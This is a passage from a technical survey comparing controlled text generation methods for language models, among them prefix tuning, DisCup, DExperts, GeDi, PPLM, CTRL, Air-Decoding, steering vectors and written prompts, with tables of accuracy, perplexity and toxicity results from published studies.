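| Focused, with plain GPT-2 in place of the general prefix | 67.9 | 40.0 | 22.4 |

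Both methods improve control with little change in perplexity, and they work best together. The last row supports the film-review explanation. Subtracting plain GPT-2's logits amplifies every difference between positive film reviews and ordinary text, including the film vocabulary, and the sentiment score drops below that of a plain prefix.

The focused method still does not remove the film reviews. In terms of probabilities, its formula is

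p ∝ p_general · (p_specific / p_general)^α

The ratio isolates the sentiment, but the program multiplies it by the distribution for film reviews. DExperts instead multiplies a similar ratio by GPT-2's own distribution. One published sample for the focused method begins "The last time I saw this film, it was a remarkable turning point". Formulaic reviews may also explain the low perplexities in the table.

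### Using a discriminator during training

A discriminator can also supply the training signal. In *DisCup*, which Zhang and Song published in 2022, the learning target is the next-token distribution after a discriminator has adjusted it. If q is this adjusted distribution, the simplest suitable loss at each position is the cross-entropy

−Σ q(v) · log p(v | x₁…xₜ₋₁, H)

where the sum runs over candidate tokens v. The method's full name, Discriminator Cooperative Unlikelihood Prompt-tuning, refers to a further element, unlikelihood training, which pushes down the probability of unwanted tokens. DisCup thus moves the discriminator's work from generation into training. The target starts from a language model's own predictions, so it gives less reward for copying the training texts word for word. A prompt trained this way can nevertheless absorb the discriminator's mistakes, such as a bias against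 a dialect.

Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Plug and Play with Prompts*, dispense with example texts as a target. GPT-2 Large continues an opening text with 30 learned vectors in front of it, a discriminator judges the continuation, and the gradient of that judgement adjusts the vectors. To let the gradient through, the method replaces each chosen token with a sharply peaked average of token embeddings. The loss has two parts:

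L = L_discriminator + λ_F · L_fluency

L_fluency, weighted by λ_F, is the average cross-entropy between the next-token distributions with and without the learned vectors. It has the same purpose as PPLM's KL penalty.

They measured what happens without this term, using one draft per opening. Style accuracy comes from a separate classifier.

| | Film sentiment: accuracy | Perplexity | Yelp sentiment: accuracy | Perplexity | Yelp distinct-1 |
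|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned vectors | 29.2% | 12.5 | 39.6% | 11.7 | 0.86 |
| Discriminator loss only | 35.4% | 60.3 | 41.7% | 81.7 | 0.38 |
| Both losses | 61.5% | 25.0 | 57.3% | 20.6 | 0.90 |

Without the fluency term, the learned vectors made the model generate repetitive, incoherent text that scored well on the discriminator, but the separate classifier rarely detected the target attribute in it. Adding the term improved both control and fluency, so the two goals did not conflict at this point. Even with the term, perplexity was about twice that of the unsteered model.

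Choosing the best of three drafts raised accuracy above 91 per cent on both datasets. The selection used only perplexity and distinct-n, which should not favour the desired sentiment so strongly. The single-draft figures are therefore a safer guide to what the vectors achieve. Training the vectors required 480 opening texts, although the discriminators were trained on thousands of labelled examples.

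The strength of a plain prefix can't be adjusted at the time of use. The weight of a contrastive loss, DisCup's adjustment and λ_F are all training settings, so changing them means training a new prompt. Focused Prefix Tuning gives the user a setting, α, but the method needs a second pass through the model for each token. It took 2.5 seconds to generate a sample, compared with 1.3 seconds for a plain prefix.

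### Influence that fades as the text grows

A prefix has a fixed length, but the text after it keeps growing. If a model attended equally to every position, a 20-position prefix would receive 29 per cent of the attention after 50 tokens of text and 7 per cent after 256.

Yang and colleagues measured how text length affects control in Air-Decoding, which obtains its positive and negative guiding models by giving GPT-2 different prefixes. With a maximum length of 50 tokens, 97.2 per cent of the texts were on the right topic, compared with 87.0 per cent at 256 tokens. The decline occurred within the texts, where the topic score fell from 93.2 in the first halves to 85.8 in the second halves. Attention to the prefix fell over the same span. It also fell when the prefix was a written label such as "Very positive:", so the problem is not specific to learned vectors.

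Their remedy, DTPA, adds a bonus to the attention scores of the prefix positions before the head turns the scores into shares:

new score = score + α · log(l / l_pre)

Here l is the total length so far, including the prefix, and l_pre is the length of the prefix. The bonus multiplies each prefix position's weight by (l / l_pre)^α before normalisation. With α = ½ and equal attention otherwise, the prefix in the example would get 43 per cent of the attention after 50 tokens and 22 per cent after 256. Its influence still declines, but more slowly than without the bonus. For sentiment and topics, DTPA gives a similar bonus to the opening text when the base model computes its own probabilities.

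At 256 tokens, DTPA raised topic accuracy from 87.0 to 89.1 per cent, recovering about a fifth of the accuracy lost in longer texts. Sentiment accuracy rose from 92.5 to about 97 per cent, though DTPA also used written labels for sentiment, which may explain part of the gain. Average toxicity barely changed, from 23.6 to 23.5. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the loss of attention causes the decline in longer texts. The modest gain on topics suggests that this loss explains at most part of the decline, or that the bonus only partly corrects it.

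The cost was a higher perplexity, which went from 22.9 to 33.0 on 256-token topic texts. They suggest that stronger attention to the prefix distracts the model from the context. Their own tests on 50-token texts point elsewhere:

| Topic control, 50 tokens | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 97.6% | 31.8 |
| Bonus for the prefix only | 97.5% | 31.8 |
| Bonus for the opening text only | 97.7% | 38.7 |
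| Both | 98.2% | 39.4 |

Nearly all of the increase came from the bonus for the opening text, and the sentiment results show the same pattern. Too large a bonus does more damage. On sentiment, raising α from ½ to 1 increased perplexity from 38.0 to 71.4 and slightly reduced accuracy.

### Interference between prefixes

A user who wants a positive text about sport could use one prefix for sentiment and another for topic. The two prefixes and the text then share a fixed amount of attention. If each prefix would receive 20 per cent on its own, together they receive about 17 per cent each, and the text's share falls from 80 to 67 per cent.

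Gu and colleagues identify a deeper problem with combining prefixes for multi-aspect control. A prefix for positive sentiment leads to typical positive texts, which in their data are film reviews, and a prefix for sport leads to typical sports news. Combining the two steers the model toward a point midway between these groups, but texts with both attributes may lie elsewhere, among the unusual members of each group, such as an enthusiastic match report.

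Their method looks for that overlap. An encoder maps each training text to a point, and a small network turns that point into a prefix from which the frozen model should be able to reconstruct the text. Training also uses one loss to make the attributes distinguishable and another to pull the centres of the sentiment, topic and toxicity datasets closer together. A search then finds a point whose nearest neighbours include texts with each desired attribute, and the frozen model generates text using that point's prefix.

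| | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prefixes, joined end to end | 67.3% | 71.8% | 92.6% | 54.6 |
| Contrastive prefixes, semi-supervised version | 74.4% | 76.9% | 92.7% | 31.9 |
| Search for the overlap | 86.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 28.4 |
| The same, without pulling the datasets together | 71.6% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 71.5 |

The last row suggests that much of the interference comes from the training data. When film reviews, news and online comments stay far apart, the search has to use regions with few texts, which reduces both control and fluency. A prefix's tendency to copy its training texts is therefore more harmful when several prefixes, each trained on a different source, are combined.

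The overlap method needs the data for all attributes at once, so adding an attribute means retraining. Focused Prefix Tuning trains each attribute separately and adds up the logits. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it averaged 86.5 per cent over the same three kinds of attribute, against 87.0 for the overlap method. It did better on topics, at 88.0 per cent against 84.7, and worse on sentiment, at 77.8 against 85.7. Adding logits multiplies the distributions without rescaling them, so a word twice as probable as another under all three attributes becomes eight times as probable. This should make the text more predictable and less varied, much like a lower temperature.

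Another option is to train the prefixes together. Clive, Cao and Rei (2022), in *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, use one general prefix for the task and a second that depends on a label, such as the subject area of the data or the desired length of a simplified text. Each layer attends to both prefixes along with the real tokens, and both are trained on the same examples, so they can adapt to one another. This requires training texts that have the relevant labels, which the separate collections of film reviews, news and comments do not provide.

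## Decoding-time methods and learned prompts compared on the same base models

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers compared decoding-time methods and learned prompts mainly on GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models. Most comparisons came from groups introducing their own methods, and each group chose its own opening texts, classifiers and settings.

Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, later tested 12 systems under shared conditions, including CTRL, PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and DisCup. Only 10 of the 44 papers they considered at one stage came with both code and trained models. They scored each attribute by averaging the results of three classifiers. The scores differed substantially from the published ones, and most were worse. The exact scores below are therefore less reliable than differences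 that recur across studies.

### Sentiment and topic control

Zhong and colleagues compared seven methods when they introduced Air-Decoding, which compresses a discriminator's scores before using them. For sentiment, they used each method to generate 100 continuations of each of 15 short openings, 50 meant to be positive and 50 negative. For topics, they used each method to continue 20 openings in four news categories. Classifiers measured accuracy, and three annotators rated fluency out of 5.

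| | Sentiment accuracy | Perplexity | Fluency | Topic accuracy | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prefix | 62.2% | 38.5 | 3.52 | 72.7% | 64.4 | 3.05 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 75.7% | 35.3 | 3.63 | 88.5% | 70.3 | 2.94 |
| DisCup | 95.2% | 39.1 | 3.47 | – | – | – |
| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.9 | 3.56 | – | – | – |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 | 94.3% | 104.5 | 2.42 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 | – | – | – |
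| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 | 97.2% | 31.2 | 3.87 |

GeDi and DExperts beat the plain prefix on sentiment by more than 30 percentage points, but their fluency ratings were 0.9 and 0.5 points lower. The plain prefix had little effect, scoring close to the 50 per cent or so expected without any control. DisCup, which learns its prompt by training with a discriminator, controlled sentiment as well as GeDi and DExperts and was almost as fluent as the plain prefix. Air-Decoding did best on every measure in the table.

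The annotators also rated how well each text fitted its opening. On sentiment, the plain and contrastive prefixes scored 2.81 and 2.96 out of 5, while every other method scored at least 3.24. The prefixes probably scored worse because their texts tend to drift into film reviews, which does not reduce fluency ratings.

The gaps between methods are uncertain for several reasons. Zhong and colleagues were testing their own method, and they reported each method at only one control strength. Compared with the values each method's developers usually used, they set GeDi's strength far higher and DExperts' somewhat lower. They also left out unmodified GPT-2, so the table ranks the methods but doesn't show how much fluency each one lost.

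DisCup had two advantages on sentiment. It used GPT-2 Large, because its developers had released prompts only for that model, while the other methods in the table used GPT-2 Medium. It also sampled from the 20 most probable tokens instead of 200, which by itself lowers perplexity considerably. Air-Decoding still outperformed DisCup when run on GPT-2 Large with 200-token sampling, reaching 96.2 per cent accuracy, a perplexity of 18.6 and a fluency of 4.01.

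Other experiments suggest that GeDi loses fluency even without the extreme setting. Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, ran GeDi at its usual strength on 5,000 neutral openings from web pages. It produced the right sentiment in 86 per cent of positive attempts and 91 per cent of negative ones, but its perplexity was two to three times that of unmodified GPT-2. DExperts reached 94 and 96 per cent, with perplexity about 1.6 times GPT-2's.

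### Openings with the opposite sentiment

Neutral openings are an easy test. Liu and colleagues also collected openings that GPT-2 had continued negatively in all 25 attempts, and tried to steer the continuations towards positive text. *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) compared decoding-time methods with learned prompts on the same kinds of openings. The last column below gives the paper's measure of how often the text drifted into the subject matter of the film reviews used in training.

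| Steering towards positive text | Neutral openings | Negative openings | Perplexity | Drift into film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 113.5 | 3.5% |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 123.6 | 3.1% |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 60.6 | 3.5% |
| FUDGE | 96.9% | 56.0% | 228.8 | 1.8% |
| Plain learned prompt | 78.1% | 40.9% | 38.2 | 69.6% |
| DisCup | 95.0% | 65.0% | 48.7 | 3.2% |

The plain learned prompt overcame negative openings slightly more often than DExperts did, probably because it changed the subject. An enthusiastic film review counts as positive even if the opening was about something else. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they generated text directly from the positive expert in DExperts. After negative openings, 43.8 per cent of the expert's continuations were positive, more than with the full method, but it tended to steer everything towards films and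 had higher perplexity.

DisCup turned 65 per cent of continuations positive with very little drift. Its training also penalises unwanted tokens, which improved control considerably and raised perplexity slightly. Without this penalty, the score on negative openings was only 49.9 per cent and perplexity was 44.2.

FUDGE had the strongest control of the decoding-time methods and by far the worst perplexity. The same was true when the target was negative text. After positive openings, DisCup produced negative text 68.8 per cent of the time with a perplexity of 45.6, compared with 66.8 per cent and 265.8 for FUDGE, and 64.0 per cent and 67.1 for DExperts.

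PPLM's results depend heavily on its settings. It was among the more fluent methods in Zhong and colleagues' test, which used a step size of 0.03. Liu and colleagues used a step size of 0.20, which they selected on 20 openings for the toxicity task. They did not repeat the search for sentiment because it required too much computation. They attribute PPLM's high average perplexity to a few texts with extremely high values, which suggests that the larger steps occasionally made the text completely incoherent.

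### PPLM against CTRL

Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with CTRL, the model trained on control codes. Human judges saw pairs of texts, one from each system, without knowing which system had written which.

| | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM, with ranking | 56.0% | 3.61 | 70.0% | 3.36 |
| CTRL | 50.0% | 3.63 | 76.7% | 3.54 |

PPLM was slightly better on topics and CTRL on sentiment, but neither difference is convincing. CTRL picks tokens almost greedily, so it generated only one text per opening, for a total of 100 texts for topics and 30 for sentiment. The sentiment scores correspond to 21 texts out of 30 for PPLM and 23 for CTRL.

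CTRL's results also differed widely between topics, which its average doesn't show. All of its religious texts were on topic, compared with half of the political ones and a quarter of the legal ones. Each figure is based on 20 texts. The comparison covered only the five topics that CTRL had codes for.

Besides using a different method of control, CTRL had nearly five times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that PPLM steered, while PPLM could choose among ten drafts. The result still shows that a small model with gradient steering and selection could roughly match a much larger one trained for control, though the small model used much more computation per text.

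CTRL did far worse in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. After neutral openings, it produced the requested sentiment about 62 per cent of the time, whether positive or negative. After negative openings, it wrote positive text only 18.9 per cent of the time, about half as often as DExperts. Its perplexity was 36 to 44, compared with 29 for unmodified GPT-2.

The opening texts probably explain much of the difference. CTRL's sentiment codes stand for Amazon reviews, and Dathathri and colleagues used short phrases that could easily begin one, such as "The chicken" and "The lake". Liu and colleagues used the first halves of sentences from the web, most of which could not begin a review. They conclude that CTRL behaves like an ordinary language model outside the domain of its code, with fluent text and little control. This supports the earlier inference that an opening can override a control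 code, although the two studies also sampled tokens differently.

### A control token and PPLM on the same chatbot

Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches more fairly in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* by using the same base model for both, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters trained on Reddit conversations. For the control-token version, they fine-tuned it on dialogues and added the name of a style to the context in 75 per cent of the examples. For PPLM, they fine-tuned the same base model on the same dialogues without style names and trained a one-layer classifier to supply the gradients.

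They tested 217 styles, including "Anxious", "Scholarly" and "Sarcastic". In a simpler test, they fine-tuned both versions on film reviews instead and controlled only whether the text was very positive or very negative. For PPLM, the training times below cover only the classifier.

| | Control token | PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Right sentiment | 82.2% | 76.7% |
| Time per text | 3.0 s | 69.4 s |
| Training time | 10.5 hours | 0.4 hours |
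| Right style out of 217 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Time per reply | 1.7 s | 45.6 s |
| Training time | 9.6 hours | 13.5 hours |

The sentiment scores are close, differing by five of the 90 texts per method. However, PPLM's 76.7 per cent came from choosing the best of ten drafts. With a single draft it scored 66.7 per cent, and the control token's score also came from a single draft.

With 217 styles, the control token was clearly better. Both scores were low, but random guessing would give 0.5 per cent, and the classifier identified the intended style in only 13 per cent of human-written replies. Both methods also had to begin each reply with three words copied from a human reply in an unrelated style. In a separate test without this handicap, the control token scored 11.7 per cent. A one-layer classifier probably cannot give useful gradients for so many overlapping styles, such as "Kind", "Caring"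 and "Warm".

The scoring may favour the control token somewhat. The dialogues had no style labels, so Smith and colleagues labelled them with a classifier trained on a separate set of conversations about images, and scored the replies with a classifier trained on the same set. But people who chatted with the model also picked the right style from five options more often with the control token (34.9 per cent of the time) than without it (18.2 per cent).

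The same people rated the model as less human with the control token (3.77 out of 5) than without it (4.10). Its ratings for empathy, relevance and engagement did not differ significantly. Smith and colleagues did not collect such ratings for PPLM, so the study shows which method gave more control but not which one damaged the conversation more. They did find that larger PPLM steps increased control until the text degenerated.

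### Avoiding toxic text

Researchers usually compare methods on toxicity by counting how many openings lead to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test, along with 100,000 openings taken from web pages, and applied it to the smallest GPT-2. Liu and colleagues later repeated the test on GPT-2 Large with some of the same methods. Both studies scored toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier. The figures below are for nontoxic openings.

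| | Toxic at least once (Gehman and colleagues) | Toxic at least once (Liu and colleagues) | Perplexity (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 48% | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Control token | 44% | – | – |
| Further training on the least toxic documents | 23% | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| PPLM | 17% | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | – | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | – | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The control token made little difference. Gehman and colleagues further trained GPT-2 on about 150,000 random web documents, each marked as toxic or non-toxic. Only about 2 per cent of documents in that collection score above 0.5 for toxicity, so the non-toxic token probably preceded nearly all the training text and gave the model very little information. Training on only the least toxic 2 per cent of documents, without any token, worked much better. The weak result is therefore stronger evidence against this choice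 of labels than against control tokens in general.

PPLM appears to be the best method in Gehman and colleagues' study and useless in Liu and colleagues', partly because Gehman and colleagues gave it an easier test. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for GPT-2, so they generated only 10 continuations per opening instead of 25. If every opening were equally risky, this alone would lower unmodified GPT-2's figure from 48 to 23 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because some openings are much riskier than others. PPLM also sampled from only the ten most probable tokens, which excludes many rare insults, and it used a larger GPT-2 model. When Liu and colleagues gave PPLM the same number of attempts and the same sampling rule as the other methods, its advantage disappeared.

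Gehman and colleagues measured how well the modified models predicted ordinary web text, not how fluent their generated text was. The control token raised perplexity on the web text only from 18.0 to 18.9, and they gave no figure for PPLM. In the later study, GeDi more than doubled the perplexity of the output, while DExperts removed more toxicity and raised perplexity by about a quarter. Human judges found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2. They rated its text less toxic than GPT-2's more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points. That gap is smaller than the one in the table partly because the judges compared single continuations, most of which are harmless with either model.

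Liu and colleagues included no learned prompts in this test, but Zhong and colleagues included them in theirs. Zhong's team used 203 nontoxic openings that tended to draw toxic continuations from language models. Toxicity here is the classifier's average score out of 100.

| | Toxicity | Perplexity | Human fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prefix | 49.2 | 92.2 | 2.37 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 21.7 | 85.3 | – |
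| DisCup | 14.8 | 63.9 | 3.04 |
| PPLM | 30.0 | 148.5 | – |
| GeDi | 20.5 | 166.0 | – |
| DExperts | 20.0 | 58.1 | 3.36 |
| Air-Decoding | 18.5 | 48.3 | 3.56 |

DisCup had the lowest toxicity, again helped by a larger base model, though this time it sampled from 200 tokens, as Air-Decoding did. Zhong and colleagues copied the rows that have no human ratings from an earlier paper. They ran DExperts at a strength of 0.9, less than half the 2.0 its developers used for toxicity, so it could probably have removed more.

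The plain prefix controlled toxicity worst and also had the lowest human fluency rating, although it had been fluent on sentiment. It was probably less fluent on toxicity because it was trained on online comments instead of film reviews and reproduced the comments' careless writing. DExperts was also trained on comments, but its anti-expert cancels most of the style it shares with the expert.

### How control and fluency varied between methods

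Across these experiments, methods with strong discriminators tended to gain control and lose fluency. This was clearest for GeDi and FUDGE, and milder for DExperts. Plain prefixes and CTRL usually produced readable text with weaker control, although the toxicity results show that a prefix can fail at both fluency and control. PPLM's control was often weak even when its text was poor.

DisCup and Air-Decoding show that a method's family does not determine its position on the trade-off between control and fluency. DisCup is a learned prompt with control as strong as a discriminator's. Air-Decoding acts during generation, but annotators found its text more fluent than text generated with the prefixes alone. Those same trained prefixes scored 62 per cent when used directly to generate positive and negative text, and 97 per cent when Air-Decoding used them to guide an unmodified GPT-2.

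DisCup and Air-Decoding probably succeed in large part because their discriminators mainly affect words that are already likely under the base model. DisCup takes its training candidates from the frozen model's most probable next tokens, and Air-Decoding's compressed scores leave more of the base model's most probable tokens near the top of the ranking. DExperts also limits its candidates in this way when run with its developers' procedure, which may be why it stayed more fluent than GeDi in their tests.

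This feature may also reduce variety. In Zhong and colleagues' sentiment test, the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.65 for DExperts, 0.55 for Air-Decoding and 0.46 for DisCup. DisCup's narrower sampling accounts for some of the difference.

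## Instruction-tuned models: written prompts against guided decoding and steering vectors

Instruction tuning trains a model on many examples of requests followed by responses that fulfil them. The model learns p(x | request) directly, so a written request works much like one of CTRL's control codes.

Requests also avoid some weaknesses of control codes. A user can request any attribute that words can describe. Ignoring a request would also greatly increase the model's training loss, because most of a response's content depends on the request. Ignoring a code increases the loss less, because the model can soon infer an ordinary document's source from its text. The training responses are also mostly well written, which tends to make the model's ordinary output more fluent than a base model's.

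### Written requests and guided decoding

In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) tested whether the discriminator methods developed for GPT-2 still had an advantage. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of three seven-billion-parameter models from 2023 (Mistral, Falcon and MPT). They ran the comparison on some of the 17 writing-task datasets in their benchmark, ConGenBench.

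For sentiment and toxicity, each method continued 50 openings, and three crowdworkers rated each continuation from 1 to 10 for the attribute and for fluency. The written prompt was a simple instruction, such as "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment", which the researchers did not refine. One researcher also wrote continuations by hand for comparison. NeuroLogic completes the text greedily after each candidate token and scores the result.

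| Mistral 7B | Non-toxic | Fluency | Positive | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 7.54 | 8.04 | 7.48 |
| Base model, no control | 6.48 | 7.49 | 7.26 | 7.60 |
| Base model, FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.68 | 7.63 | 7.25 |
| Base model, DExperts | 7.22 | 7.15 | 7.39 | 6.84 |
| Base model, Air-Decoding | 6.57 | 6.92 | 7.02 | 6.63 |
| Instruction-tuned, FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.61 | 7.49 | 7.10 |
| Instruction-tuned, NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.24 |
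| Instruction-tuned, written request | 7.86 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 7.44 |

The raters used only a small part of the scale. On sentiment, less than one point separates the scores for uncontrolled text and the human writer's text, so the request's lead of 0.62 over FUDGE is relatively large. Scores typically varied by about half a point, which makes any single comparison uncertain, but for all three models and on both tasks, the better of two prompts, one with examples and one without, scored higher for the attribute than every guided method.

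Instruction tuning did not improve guided decoding, as FUDGE and NeuroLogic scored about the same on Mistral with and without it. Air-Decoding had the best results on GPT-2 in its developers' tests, but it did worst here and made the text less positive than using no control. A method's ranking evidently depends a great deal on who tests it and on which model.

Written prompts also did well on attributes without a labelled dataset, such as excitement. To train discriminators for these attributes, Ashok and Póczos had the model continue the openings and a language model label the continuations. For exciting story endings, the prompt scored 7.53, the human writer 7.44 and FUDGE 6.97.

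Requests failed more often when they concerned the form of the text. When asked for a continuation of one to ten words, Mistral complied 78 per cent of the time, but it wrote exactly five words only 12 per cent of the time and never produced exactly two verbs. People did these tasks almost perfectly. Guiding the same model with NeuroLogic raised its success rate for writing exactly two sentences from 92 to 100 per cent, but the model did worse on word counts and still never produced exactly two verbs.

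### How a steering vector works

Steering vectors change the hidden states, as PPLM does, but much more cheaply, because they need no gradients during generation. The usual recipe, *difference of means*, takes the hidden states in one layer for texts with and without the attribute:

w = (average hidden state with the attribute) − (average hidden state without it)

During generation, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the same layer's hidden state at each token:

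h ← h + α · w

Here α is the control strength. The addition takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's hidden states, which users of a commercial model usually don't have.

Like PPLM's sentiment edits, the vector shifts the hidden state by the same amount whether or not the text already has the target sentiment. Suppose one number in the hidden state averages 1 in negative texts and 3 in positive texts, and rarely exceeds 4. The vector then adds 2α to it. With α = 1, a typical negative text moves from 1 to 3, the average for positive texts, but a typical positive text moves from 3 to 5, a value that real texts rarely reach.

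This can easily lead to repetition. If the vector stands for carrots, it raises the probability of "carrot" at every token, including right after the model has written the word. Each repetition then makes another more likely, as Holtzman and colleagues found with ordinary text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes hidden states drifting from their natural range as the strength grows or the additions accumulate. Restoring each hidden state to its original length and penalizing repeated tokens reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. Removing loops normally raises perplexity, so the fall suggests the correction also removed other errors.

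*Why Steering Works* (2026) includes this drift in a formula where the model's ability declines as steering moves hidden states further from those the later layers can interpret. The formula assumes this decline, although it matches experimental results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that the strength needed may differ between texts, so a single α can be too weak for some and too strong for others.

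A steering vector may also point in the wrong direction for a particular text. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divided the hidden states for one attribute into clusters and computed a vector for each cluster. These vectors differed considerably from the overall vector. According to earlier work cited in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), difference-of-means vectors move behaviour in the opposite direction of the one intended on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs.

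### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on the instruction-tuned versions of Google's 2024 Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. Each concept came with 144 example texts, half of which contained it. To test steering, the model answered ten general instructions per concept while working the concept into its reply.

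GPT-4o-mini gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For steering vectors, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half. For prompting, a language model wrote the prompt.

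They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| | Detection | Steering, Gemma 2 2B | Steering, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
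| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting performed best on both models and improved with model size, while the steering vectors did not improve. The difference of means was as good as any method at detecting a concept but poor at adding one. A direction that distinguishes texts about the Golden Gate Bridge from other texts may not make a model write well about the bridge when added. ReFT-r1 did better, probably because its vector was trained partly to make good responses more likely. For every steering method, instruction scores fell steadily as the strength increased.

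Some of the gap may come from the choice of concepts. Wu and colleagues took them from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, many of which concern particular words instead of broader themes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the result for sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA, but prompting still did better. They remark that the comparison can seem unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions, though for a user who only wants the text, that advantage is a reason to write a prompt.

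### What steering does to reasoning

A steered reply can be grammatical and still make no sense. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving Llama models 171 exam questions from 57 subjects. The models had to explain their reasoning while showing one of 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic. For steering, the researchers used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a written description into changes to several sparse autoencoder features. GPT-4o-mini scored the explanations out of 5 for behaviour and coherence.

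| Llama 8B | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Written request | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |

Steering produced more of the behaviour than the written request did, but it halved the coherence score and lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The losses were smaller for Llama 70B, where coherence was 4.94 with the written request and 3.89 with steering, and accuracy was 87 and 73 per cent respectively.

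The averages hide large differences between behaviours. Explanations of exam questions are already professional and analytical, so steering could add little of either quality. Steering did the most damage with behaviours that rarely occur in such explanations. For example, when Auto Steer made the smaller model funny, coherence fell to 1.4 and accuracy to 32.2 per cent.

The written request preserved quality but raised the behaviour score by only 0.2 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. Sprejer and colleagues report Auto Steer at only one strength, so a weaker edit might have matched the request's small effect with less damage. Some of the lost accuracy also comes from replies that never gave an answer in the required format, which counted as wrong.

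### Adding a concept and removing toxicity

Prompting is not the best method for every task. Macocco and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning and three kinds of steering on four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The prompt for adding a concept was a sentence such as "You are an expert of carrots", followed by a general instruction such as "Tell a story". On base models, steering could add the concept, but usually with a large loss of fluency. Prompting and fine-tuning added it more effectively and kept the text fluent.

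Steering vectors hardly added the concept to the output of instruction-tuned models. When asked to imagine a world while a vector pushed towards the concept, these models described one in good prose but left the concept out. Fluency was close to the maximum because the vector had so little effect. Steering also tended to weaken as models grew.

That failure may depend on steering strength. AxBench found that large vectors could change instruction-tuned Gemma models, and Auto Steer changed Llama. Instruction-tuned models therefore seem to resist moderate steering, perhaps because the written instruction still has a strong influence. Steering strong enough to overcome that influence may also damage the text.

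For toxicity, the order was reversed. The researchers gave the models prompts designed to draw out toxic replies, and all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning or written requests such as "Complete the text, but refrain from saying anything harmful." In ConGenBench, a written request had beaten guided decoding on toxicity, but the openings there came from ordinary web pages. A plausible but untested explanation is that a written request has less effect when the rest of the prompt calls for toxic text, while a steering vector acts on every reply in the same way. Macocco and colleagues note that more carefully designed prompts might do better, and toxicity was the only attribute they tested removing.

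### From a general tone to a particular word

How precisely the user specifies the attribute also matters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that defines each target at three levels of detail. For example, a reply should be enthusiastic at the broadest level, express enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis at the middle level, and contain the word "hooray" at the narrowest. Other targets concern personality and language features such as redundancy.

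They chose each vector's strength on separate validation questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 4 on the concept, the instruction and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these scores for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three subject areas.

| | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Written prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
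| RePS, a trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For broad targets, steering worked as well as a written prompt, a much better result than in AxBench. But a prompt with three examples clearly beat steering at this level on the other two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At the narrowest level, the difference of means was useless on all three models. Raising its strength damaged the text and often still didn't produce the required word.

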